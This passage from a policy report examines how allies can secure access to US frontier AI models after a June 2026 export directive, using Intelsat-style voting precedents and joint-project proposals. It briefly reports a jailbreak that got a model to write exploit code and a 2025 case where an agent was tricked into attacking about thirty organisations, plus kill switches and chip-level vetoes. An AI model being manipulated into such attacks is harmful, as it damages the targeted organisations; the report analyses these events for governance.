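| Stargate UAE | G42 for the site; servers undisclosed | OpenAI and Oracle | The operators, under US rules | Washington, the operators, or the UAE by cutting power |
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | Abu Dhabi government | Oracle | Abu Dhabi government | Oracle or Abu Dhabi |
| Humain's chips in Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain and its partners | Humain, under US licence conditions | Saudi Arabia; Washington can block new chips |
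| British research machines | Public bodies and universities | Universities | Public research bodies | British government, by ending funding |
| British growth zones | Private companies | Private companies | Owners and their customers | Owners; government mainly before construction |
| EU gigafactories | Mostly private investors | Private-led groups | Operators, with a public share | Owners; public funders before they pay |
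| US Department of Energy machines | Government for the sites; machines supplied by firms | National laboratories with firms | Department and firms jointly | Department or its partners |
| South Korea's A.X K1 model | SK Telecom group | Anyone with enough chips | Each user, under an open licence | Nobody, once others have copies |

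## Securing access that is hard to withdraw

A partner that hosts a data centre, helps to pay for it and has a contract with the developer can still lose access to frontier models within hours, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. An access guarantee is a commitment that a partner may keep using a model or a share of compute unless stated conditions for suspension are met. Its value depends on who gives it and on what the partner can use instead if it fails.

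### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for finding and repairing software flaws. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign nationals access to either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not single out foreign users, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

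According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same code. The company had an interest in that result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's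 own testers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. An ally that relies on friends in the State Department may therefore find they had no formal chance to object.

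On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign governments were still waiting. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

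By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told Congress that the department still had tools to limit the spread of models if developers did not cooperate.

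### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or that a foreigner receives inside it. When a customer in Paris asks Fable a question, it is unclear what the United States has exported. The model weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but Rozenshtein points out that they never leave the company's servers. A control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers.

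The export could also be the model's answer, since instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models, not particular answers. The remaining possibility is that access itself is an export. Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

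Mayer Brown adds that the letter relied partly on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A court may never rule on the order, because the department lifted the controls so soon.

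The legal doubt is of limited help to a partner, because the order took effect at once and a lawsuit can take months. A partner that asks for a copy of the weights on its own territory also gives Washington firmer legal ground, because sending weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. This would probably make the licence harder to get, but also make access harder to withdraw once the partner has the weights.

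### From published tiers to private letters

Washington had earlier tried to control AI exports with published rules. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Australia, received preferential access.
- Countries under an arms embargo faced near-total restrictions.
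- All others faced caps on the computing power they could import.

The framework was also the first American rule to place model weights under export control. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It did not restrict open-weight models. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export the controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

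Allies in the middle group objected strongly. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the framework before its main obligations took effect. The Commerce Department promised a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale, but Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in 2026, found none.

The framework let a government look up its position and plan around it. It would not have prevented the events of June 2026, because the department's power to send letters came from older law. Its threshold would also have become outdated. According to Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so the rule would not have covered their weights.

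### What allies have obtained since

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. France also argued that allies needed these models to protect their energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

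Several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick. Diplomats said the partners could have been countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The summit's joint statement pledged closer coordination and asked officials to assess the effects of frontier AI on finance, productivity and jobs.

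The European Union began negotiating for access to Mythos in late May. In September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either. A British government source quoted in ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) feared that this was a sign of what was to come. Washington is not known to have ordered either exclusion, so a partner may lose access to the latest model simply because the developer releases a new version.

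In November ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". It proposes five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain security, but none specifically on access to models. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). No ally appears to have obtained a public promise of notice before its access is suspended.

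### Three levels of risk

Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The supplier may raise prices or offer a weaker model for the same money. It may reduce supply, for instance because it wants the chips for a training run. Or the exporting side may cut the country off completely. The distinction matters because the protections differ greatly in cost. For example, a government does not need its own model to deal with a price rise.

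| Protection | Higher prices | Reduced supply | Full cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Strong | Partial | Weak if all are American |
| Reserved capacity | Strong until the contract ends | Strong | None |
| Inference on home soil | Weak | Partial | None by itself |
| Weights held locally | Partial | Strong | Partial, until permission expires or the model is outdated |
| Treaty with a notice period | Weak | Partial | Partial; gives time to prepare |
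| Open-weight models | Strong for tasks they can do | Strong on the partner's own chips | Strong, but less capable |
| Domestic fallback model | Partial | Partial | Strong, but less capable |

#### Higher prices

A supplier can overcharge a customer by roughly what it would cost the customer to leave. Suppose a ministry would have to spend $30 million to move its work to another model. Over a three-year contract, its supplier could charge up to $10 million a year more than a competitor before moving became worthwhile. If the ministry's software worked with several models and moving cost only $3 million, the supplier could charge up to $1 million a year more.

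Leicht recommends that countries own the software that connects models to their users and data, so they can switch models. He also advises against data centre deals that tie the building to a single developer. A fixed price for reserved capacity also helps, but only if the contract sets a minimum quality. Otherwise the supplier can deliver an older model at the same price.

#### Reduced supply

Governments cannot stockpile answers from an AI model as they can oil, so a shortage affects them immediately. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its capacity for domestic customers and 40% for foreign ones, then loses a fifth of the total. If it still serves domestic customers in full, only 20% of the original capacity is left for foreign customers, who lose half their service. A contract clause requiring the same percentage cut for all customers would limit their loss to 20%.

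Reserved capacity protects a partner best if the contract identifies particular servers. A right to 10% of a large pool is harder to check. Leicht warns that an exporter can always claim a technical constraint that the contract does not cover. He suggests buying inference from several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and data centres at home, so that a local problem does not cut off all access.

#### Full cut-off

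Several suppliers give much less protection against a government than against a firm. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance in a given year of interrupting service for its own reasons, and Washington has a 5% chance of restricting all American frontier models. If these events are independent and any supplier can take over the whole workload, the chance that a customer loses all service at some point is

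- 14.5% with one supplier: 1 − 0.90 × 0.95
- 6.0% with two: 1 − 0.99 × 0.95
- 5.1% with three: 1 − 0.999 × 0.95.

Adding more American suppliers can never bring the figure below 5%. The June 2026 order named only Anthropic, and the EU still had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Europe thus still had good models from a second American supplier, but the newest models from both companies were restricted.

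Woodward and Rogoyski advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

### Why a contract or a data centre is not enough

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If a developer promises a foreign ministry five years of access and the US government then forbids that access, the developer must obey the law. The ministry may not receive compensation, since contracts commonly excuse a company that cannot perform because of a government order. Anthropic complied with the June directive despite publicly disagreeing with it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy.

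A firm can still promise to apply for a licence at once, refund unused capacity, and move the customer to the best model that the law allows. In June, moving customers to another model would have preserved a good deal of their access, because the order left all of Anthropic's other models available. The firm cannot promise notice, however, if it gets none itself.

Only the lead government can limit its own freedom to act, usually through a treaty or a formal agreement between governments. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend assurances like those that countries negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published reasons for restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies, and remedies. A later act of Congress could still override the agreement, as the McMahon Act overrode Britain's atomic rights. A treaty also doesn't protect a partner if the developer goes bankrupt or retires a model,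 so the partner needs a contract with the firm as well.

Hosting the data centre does not secure access either. Even if the weights are stored there, the developer normally holds the decryption keys. Anthropic's customers on large cloud platforms also lost access in June, because the developer had to comply wherever the model was running. The letter covered transfers within a foreign country, so it would have applied to a model already running on servers in Abu Dhabi or Oslo.

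A data centre at home is still useful because the host's law governs the data there. If the host owns some of the servers, it can also load another model onto them.

Holding the weights locally makes access even harder to withdraw. In the strongest version, the model runs on isolated servers in a guarded building and needs no daily permission from abroad. Leicht recommends high-security data centres of this kind for national security work. They would keep running during a dispute, but the model would stop improving after the cut-off. This might be acceptable for translating documents, but it would be much worse for defending networks, because attackers would soon have something better.

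### Open-weight models and a domestic fallback

A government keeps any open-weight model it has downloaded, and the best of them are fairly capable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the British and American testing institutes compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
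|---|---|---|
| Took full control of a target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | about 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed that attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from these models than the table suggests. Even so, a country relying on Kimi K3 would be clearly weaker in cyber defence than one with a frontier model. The difference would matter less for sorting security alerts or reviewing routine code.

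Having the weights is only part of the fallback. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At about two kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt supports around 500,000 chips, so Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt works out at $60,000 per chip. One running copy would then cost

64 × $60,000 = $3.8 million,

and $100 million would buy about 26 copies. This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate that a national inference system for government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a foreign hosting service can close as easily as a closed model's interface. Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, which makes this advice more urgent for its allies.

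If later versions are closed, the copy in reserve grows out of date. A domestic developer reduces this risk, even if its models are behind the frontier. Even if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell only threefold a year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, a training run that costs $400 million today would cost about $44 million in two years. A country could therefore afford to train models that are two years behind the frontier, though it would have to pay for a new one regularly.

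Leicht supports a fallback of this kind but warns that a government that has spent a few hundred million on a national developer may be slow to admit that the developer is falling behind, and may force ministries and companies to use its products. He favours limited support for such developers, provided it does not come at the expense of imports, and suggests that European allies could share one, such as the French company Mistral. Britain is trying a cheaper version, in which a group of British firms is building an open-weight model on the public Isambard-AI computer.

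A fallback that nobody has tried may fail when a country needs it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which critical services switch to the fallback. A tax office might discover, for example, that the fallback model cannot read its forms, and could fix this before a real cut-off.

### Terms of a compute-for-access agreement

Leicht prefers an arrangement he calls "compute for access", in which a country provides sites, power or other help with data centres and a developer provides frontier AI in return, under a long-term agreement that governments support. The agreement covers what the government itself receives and sets conditions for later contracts with the country's companies. OpenAI's agreements with governments are an early form of this, but Leicht considers most of them too small to supply a whole economy. He thinks the technology agreement between Britain and the United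 States came closest before it stalled.

A host that reserved 10% of a 100-megawatt site would have 10 megawatts, enough to power about 5,000 chips. These could run 78 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, so the same servers could run a fallback model if the frontier model became unavailable.

The table suggests terms for such an agreement.

| Subject | What the partner should seek | What the other side will want |
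|---|---|---|
| Models | Named models and their successors, within a fixed time of their American release | Freedom to delay a dangerous model |
| Quantity | Identified servers or a fixed number of hours | Payment for unused hours |
| Price | No more than similar American customers pay | Adjustment for new hardware |
| Shortages | Equal percentage cuts for all customers | Exceptions for emergencies |
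| Companies | Access on the same terms as American firms | Checks on foreign ownership and ties to China |
| Cyber defence | Continued access for named agencies when general access stops | Vetted staff and records of use |
| Military use | A list of permitted uses | A ban on other uses and on transfer to third countries |
| Suspension | Written reasons, notice and a time limit | Immediate action in an emergency |
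| End | Time to move work elsewhere; servers stay | Deletion of the frontier weights |

The clause on successors is particularly important, because an agreement that had promised ENISA only "Mythos 5" would have been worth much less by September, when version 5.1 existed.

Cyber defence is the easiest sensitive use for the lead state to accept, because a country whose hospitals and power companies repair their software also protects its partners. Anthropic had offered Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries before the executive order of June 2026. A partner state could ask Washington to name its cyber agency in advance as a trusted user, possibly through that order, which lets developers work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access to new models.

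Military use needs its own clause, because a general promise of "government access" doesn't specify which military uses are allowed. The parties could permit translation, logistics and the defence of military networks, require separate approval for intelligence analysis, and exclude target selection unless both governments agree. The lead state will want to avoid supporting a war it opposes, while the partner will want to be sure it won't lose access to the model during a war. The partner could therefore seek a promise that defensive uses continue during an armed attack on its territory.

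The developer must accept the same list, because it also sets rules for how customers may use its models. The developer may also come into conflict with its government. Rozenshtein describes how the Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic and the administration tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". An allied army that had built its systems around Anthropic's models could have had trouble working with American forces. A second approved supplier is therefore more valuable for military purposes than a slightly better model.

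### Galileo and the cost of duplication

Europe has already faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Although the United States was an ally and charged nothing for the signal, the European Union built its own system, Galileo, which began offering services in 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to cause this duplication, and that Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

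The EU budgeted about €3.4 billion for satellite navigation in 2007–2013, €7.1 billion in 2014–2020 and €9 billion in 2021–2027. These sums include EGNOS, a smaller system that makes GPS more accurate. The total is about €19.5 billion over 21 years, or a little over €0.9 billion a year.

Assurances about AI are harder to believe than those about GPS, because Washington has already cut off its allies once and private firms control the service. But fully duplicating frontier AI would cost far more than duplicating GPS. Leicht estimated that a competitive frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, more than a hundred times Galileo's yearly budget. Allies that lose faith in American promises are therefore more likely to copy only the cheaper parts, such as inference centres and models somewhat behind the frontier. Some may also buy elsewhere. CEPA, a Washington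 think tank, argues that the June order has already led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers.

Galileo gave only limited protection to the countries that built it. British companies helped develop the system, but Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted government service after leaving the EU. It studied building its own system, then dropped the plan. A state that joins a shared European AI model should ask what would happen to its copy if it left.

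### The lead state's objection and possible compromises

Washington has a good reason to refuse access it can never withdraw. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could close the group's accounts because it ran the model itself, but it could not have cut the attackers off if they had been using a copy on a foreign ministry's own servers.

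More copies also mean more chances of theft. If each site had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, ten independent sites would have a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

of at least one theft. Cutting off the partner afterwards would not recover the stolen weights, though it would keep the next model from leaking through the same site. The power to suspend is thus more useful against misuse than against theft, which the lead state has to prevent through security conditions before it sends anything.

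Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the controls with American limits on encryption in the 1990s, which largely collapsed by 2000 as the knowledge spread. But they add that controls can fail slowly, and that a country without frontier models for months or years could suffer real harm in the meantime. A partner should therefore consider both the lead state's concern about the spread of frontier AI and its own risk of losing access when it negotiates.

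One compromise is to make suspensions narrower. The agreement could let Washington block a user, an organisation or a dangerous type of request before it blocks a country. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported jailbreak this way, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. If a narrow measure is not enough, the partner could fall back to the previous model instead of losing service.

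Locally held weights could run on permission that expires. If each permission lasts 30 days and the developer renews it daily, the partner would still have about 30 days to move its essential services if Washington stopped the renewals. Monthly renewal would be much less safe, because a dispute might begin with one day left. The parties could choose a long period for ordinary office work and a short one for tools like Mythos, which can do a great deal of damage in 30 days.

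An emergency suspension could also end automatically unless the lead government justifies it. A 14-day limit would have ended the June restrictions on 26 June, four days before Washington lifted them. Washington would also have had to give reasons, which would have helped more than the four days because Anthropic's customers and their governments spent those weeks guessing what would satisfy it.

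The two governments' testing institutes could examine the evidence together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. The lead state could still act first in an emergency, but it would have to show its partner's experts why. Those experts would need access to the model, and Britain's institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

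## Giving smaller members a say in a joint AI project

An access guarantee lets a partner use somebody else's models. A partner that also wants to influence how developers train those models and when they release them would need a joint project, in which several states and firms build frontier AI together. Governments have not set up such a project, but researchers have proposed some. One of their main precedents is a satellite organisation from the 1960s.

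### Intelsat

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Half of its shares went to communications companies and half to the general public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, which would own the satellites.

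The United States could have built the satellite system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) points out that Comsat raised $200 million from investors and had already ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But Washington wanted a political victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and a purely American system would have served these aims badly. The system also needed ground stations abroad, which other countries had to build or let Americans build. And the government expected that if it did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a system mainly for rich countries.

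The first agreement, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), gave members votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites. The US share was 60.1%, and a limit on later members' shares kept it above half. Comsat cast the American votes, so it could settle ordinary questions by itself. But on fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points, so the United States needed allies with at least 12.5% of the votes. If the members had not decided within 60 days, the margin for some of these subjects fell to 8.5 points.

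Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore block a proposal for 60 days if they voted together, but after that the United States could pass it with the votes of the other three. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States had insisted on including these three countries as a counterweight to Europe. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

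Comsat also managed Intelsat. It prepared the budgets and chose the contractors, but needed the members' approval for any contract above $500,000. Members could nominate technicians to help assess the designs, and their companies could use inventions from the shared work on Intelsat equipment without paying royalties. A member could leave with three months' notice, but still had to pay towards contracts that Intelsat had already signed.

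#### The promise to renegotiate

The allies accepted American control partly because it was supposed to be temporary. The members had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The permanent arrangements had to give every party a chance to contribute to policy. The members hoped to have them in force by January 1970.

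But the old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States kept its majority while the talks continued. The negotiations took 27 months, and the permanent agreement took effect only in February 1973. Smaller partners in an AI project could protect themselves better with a clause that ended the lead partner's extra votes on a fixed date, even if talks were unfinished.

The new treaty, which the United Nations (1981) published in its treaty series, capped any one member's vote on the board at 40% and divided the excess equally among the others. The board could take an important decision in either of two ways:

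- at least four governors voted for it and together held two-thirds of the votes
- all governors but three voted for it, however many votes they held.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but they could still use the second rule. Under that rule, seventeen governors on a board of twenty could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States could therefore no longer veto a decision unless three other governors voted with it.

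Comsat lost its management role more gradually. It stayed on as manager under contract for six years, and then Intelsat's own staff took over. The staff had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still hope to win some of it.

#### Why the United States accepted

In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), the chief American negotiator said Comsat had given way because its managers could see that Intelsat was becoming a different organisation. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and American use of the satellites was growing more slowly than everyone else's. The United States was therefore giving up votes that it expected to lose anyway. Washburn was describing his own achievement fourteen years later, and he also recalled that Comsat's chairman had seen the outcome as a loss.

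The United States had also got most of what it wanted by then. It had chosen satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited developing countries because the ground stations could be simpler. By 1969, Intelsat covered every inhabited continent. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the United States was willing to give up influence later in return for speed and control at the start.

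The United States also had sources of power besides its votes. European governments wanted the right to launch their own regional satellites but did not yet have a suitable rocket. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, Johnson proposed to Comsat's president in January 1971 that the United States promise to launch such a satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members found that it would not seriously harm the organisation. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if Washington was opposed. A lead state in an AI project could similarly accept a cap on its votes but still use export licences to decide who gets chips.

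The other members were satisfied enough to approve the agreement. According to the American Presidency Project, 73 of the 79 voted for it, four abstained and none voted against.

This satellite bargain would be harder to repeat with AI. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Washington gave up little by promising to share control later. If it expects its lead in AI to grow, it would give up more by making the same promise. On the other hand, the United States cannot make enough AI chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands, whereas it needed no foreign technology to build satellites.

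### Why thresholds matter more than shares

A smaller partner may be tempted to ask for as many votes as possible. But extra votes are worthless if the lead can decide without them. The Shapley-Shubik index measures this by applying the Shapley value to voting. In each order of joining, the deciding member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's power is then

number of orders in which it decides ÷ number of possible orders.

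Suppose a lead has 52 votes and three partners have 16 each. If a proposal needs 67 votes, the lead and any one partner can pass it. The four members can join in support of the proposal in 24 different orders. A partner casts the deciding vote only when the lead joins first and that partner second, which happens in two orders, so its voting power is 2/24, or 1/12. The lead casts the deciding vote in 18 of the 24 orders.

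| Votes needed | Lead's power | Each partner's power | Partners needed to block the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0 | They cannot |
| 67 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 3 |
| 75 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 85 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The shares are the same in every row, but the partners' power ranges from none to as much as the lead's. Changing the shares does not always change their power. If the lead had 64 votes and the partners 12 each, a threshold of 67 would still give each partner 1/12 of the power.

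Intelsat's 60-day rule shows the same effect. If the Europeans voted as one bloc, with about 31% of the votes, and Canada, Japan and Australia voted as another, then at first only the European bloc could give the United States the extra votes it needed. The United States and Europe each had a power of 1/2, and the other bloc had none. Once the required margin fell, either bloc could supply enough votes, so the United States' power rose to 2/3 and each bloc had 1/6, although the Europeans had nearly four times as many votes as the other three countries.

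The index assumes that every order is equally likely, which probably overstates the partners' influence at a threshold of 67, because a lead that needs only one of them can choose the one that asks for least. At 85, the lead has to satisfy all three, but any one of them can block a decision that everyone else wants.

### Forethought's proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea: the United States runs the project day to day, and other countries have influence over relatively few decisions. Forethought presents this as work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further.

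The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to chipmaking. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China away, but it could join later.

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founders | 15% together |
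| Countries in good standing | 10% together |
| Other states, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% together |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Countries in good standing would split their 10% half equally and half by population. They could also buy access to models the project releases, and members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would be shut out of trade in AI.

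Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals and values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty leaves this condition out.

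The omission could cost the smaller founders their say. With 52 of 100 votes, the United States would need another 14.7 to reach two-thirds. But the project would sell its 23% in stages, and companies and individuals that bought shares would not get votes. If the rule counts only votes that somebody can cast, there would be 77 before the first sale, and the American share would be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%.

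The United States could then take even major decisions alone. Countries in good standing seem unlikely to have a vote either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Without their votes, the American share would be 78%. Later sales to other states would lower that share again, but would also give the United States new partners to rely on instead of the founders.

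The founders' condition solves both problems, because the United States would always need the support of five of the other eight founders. A smaller founder should insist that the treaty itself include this condition. The treaty should also base the two-thirds requirement on all shares, including unsold ones.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty applies this ban above 10²⁷ calculations. Members could change this figure and would probably have to lower it, because most of the Claude models Kaplan describes took less than a tenth as many calculations, and companies could build similar models outside the project without breaking the rule.

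Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. To stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI, the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of these countries would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model.

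Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years may be too long for the smaller members, because a country that controlled AGI for that long might no longer need anything from them when talks on the permanent arrangements began.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's allied project would give smaller members fewer formal rights. To judge who should build advanced AI, Belfield ranks private companies, a single government, and the United States with its allies on seven criteria.

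| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | Allies | One government | Companies |
| Protected against theft | One government | Allies | Companies |
| Careful testing before release | Allies | One government | Companies |
| Avoids a race with rivals | Allies | Companies | One government |
| Avoids violent conflict | Allies | Companies | One government |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | Allies | Companies | One government |
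| Feasible | Companies | One government | Allies |

Companies do badly on safety because they compete to release products quickly and do not bear all the harm they might cause. A project run by one government could guard its secrets best, but rivals might fear that government would launch a surprise attack. Belfield thinks including allies would make such an attack less likely, because a single leader would struggle to plan it in secret.

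The rankings are one researcher's judgement, and they count some advantages more than once. The order is the same for avoiding a race, avoiding conflict and preventing misuse, and a project that frightens its rivals less would naturally do well on the first two. The allied project also ranks last on feasibility, and its other advantages matter only if governments can set it up.

Belfield considers several voting systems, including unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by contribution. All of them could lead to deadlock or let others outvote the United States, so he expects Washington to keep control of decisions and consult its allies and the companies. The allies would negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns during the project (what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice"), and leave if dissatisfied ("exit"). Members could have different levels of access,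 as in the F-35 program's tiers.

The project would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot and promise to buy chips from the next generation, because other customers have already ordered the current one.
2. The project builds a data centre, probably in the United States, and trains a frontier model. Members use it through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country receive the weights.
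3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger data centre and a new model. They would face this decision again every one to two years.
4. Chip companies sell their newest products to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private developers join it or build smaller models.
5. The project offers rival states such as China information and possibly inspections, but not membership.

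A member's threat to leave is strongest just before phase 3 begins, or before each later expansion, when the project needs that member's money or equipment again. Even then, the threat may be weak. If a member that pays 5% of the costs leaves, the others can cover its share by paying about 5% more each. A sole supplier such as the Netherlands could do more damage by leaving.

Phase 4 would further weaken smaller members' threat to leave. Until then, a country that leaves can buy frontier AI from a private American company. Afterwards, the project might be the only developer with enough new chips to build it, so leaving would mean giving up the best models. Smaller members would therefore need firm rights to access the models, and preferably votes, before agreeing to phase 4.

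### Technical vetoes

Voting rights give smaller members little influence if the lead partner can ignore the result. Some researchers hope chips could enforce the members' decisions. Belfield describes a version called multiparty control, in which chips would start a training run only after every party had approved it.

The developer could put the details of the training run into a file and calculate a short code from it, which would change if anybody altered the file. Each member that approves the run would sign the code with its own secret key. A security module on every chip would check the signatures and block the run unless every member had signed. The members could also require fewer signatures, such as six out of nine, and the chips would then enforce that voting rule.

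Belfield wrote in 2024 that work on such features had begun, but engineers still had to develop versions that did not cost too much, slow the chips down or create new security problems. Protected areas for sensitive calculations were common on ordinary chips but less common on the most advanced AI chips. He expected the features to arrive in later generations of chips, so a project that used existing hardware would have to rely on inspectors and contracts.

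Even a working system would have gaps. A member can judge a training run only if it has experts who understand the file. Nvidia and most other leading chip designers are American, and the US government might order them to provide a way around the signatures, so the other members would need to examine the design themselves. A veto over training also gives members no control over a model that already exists.

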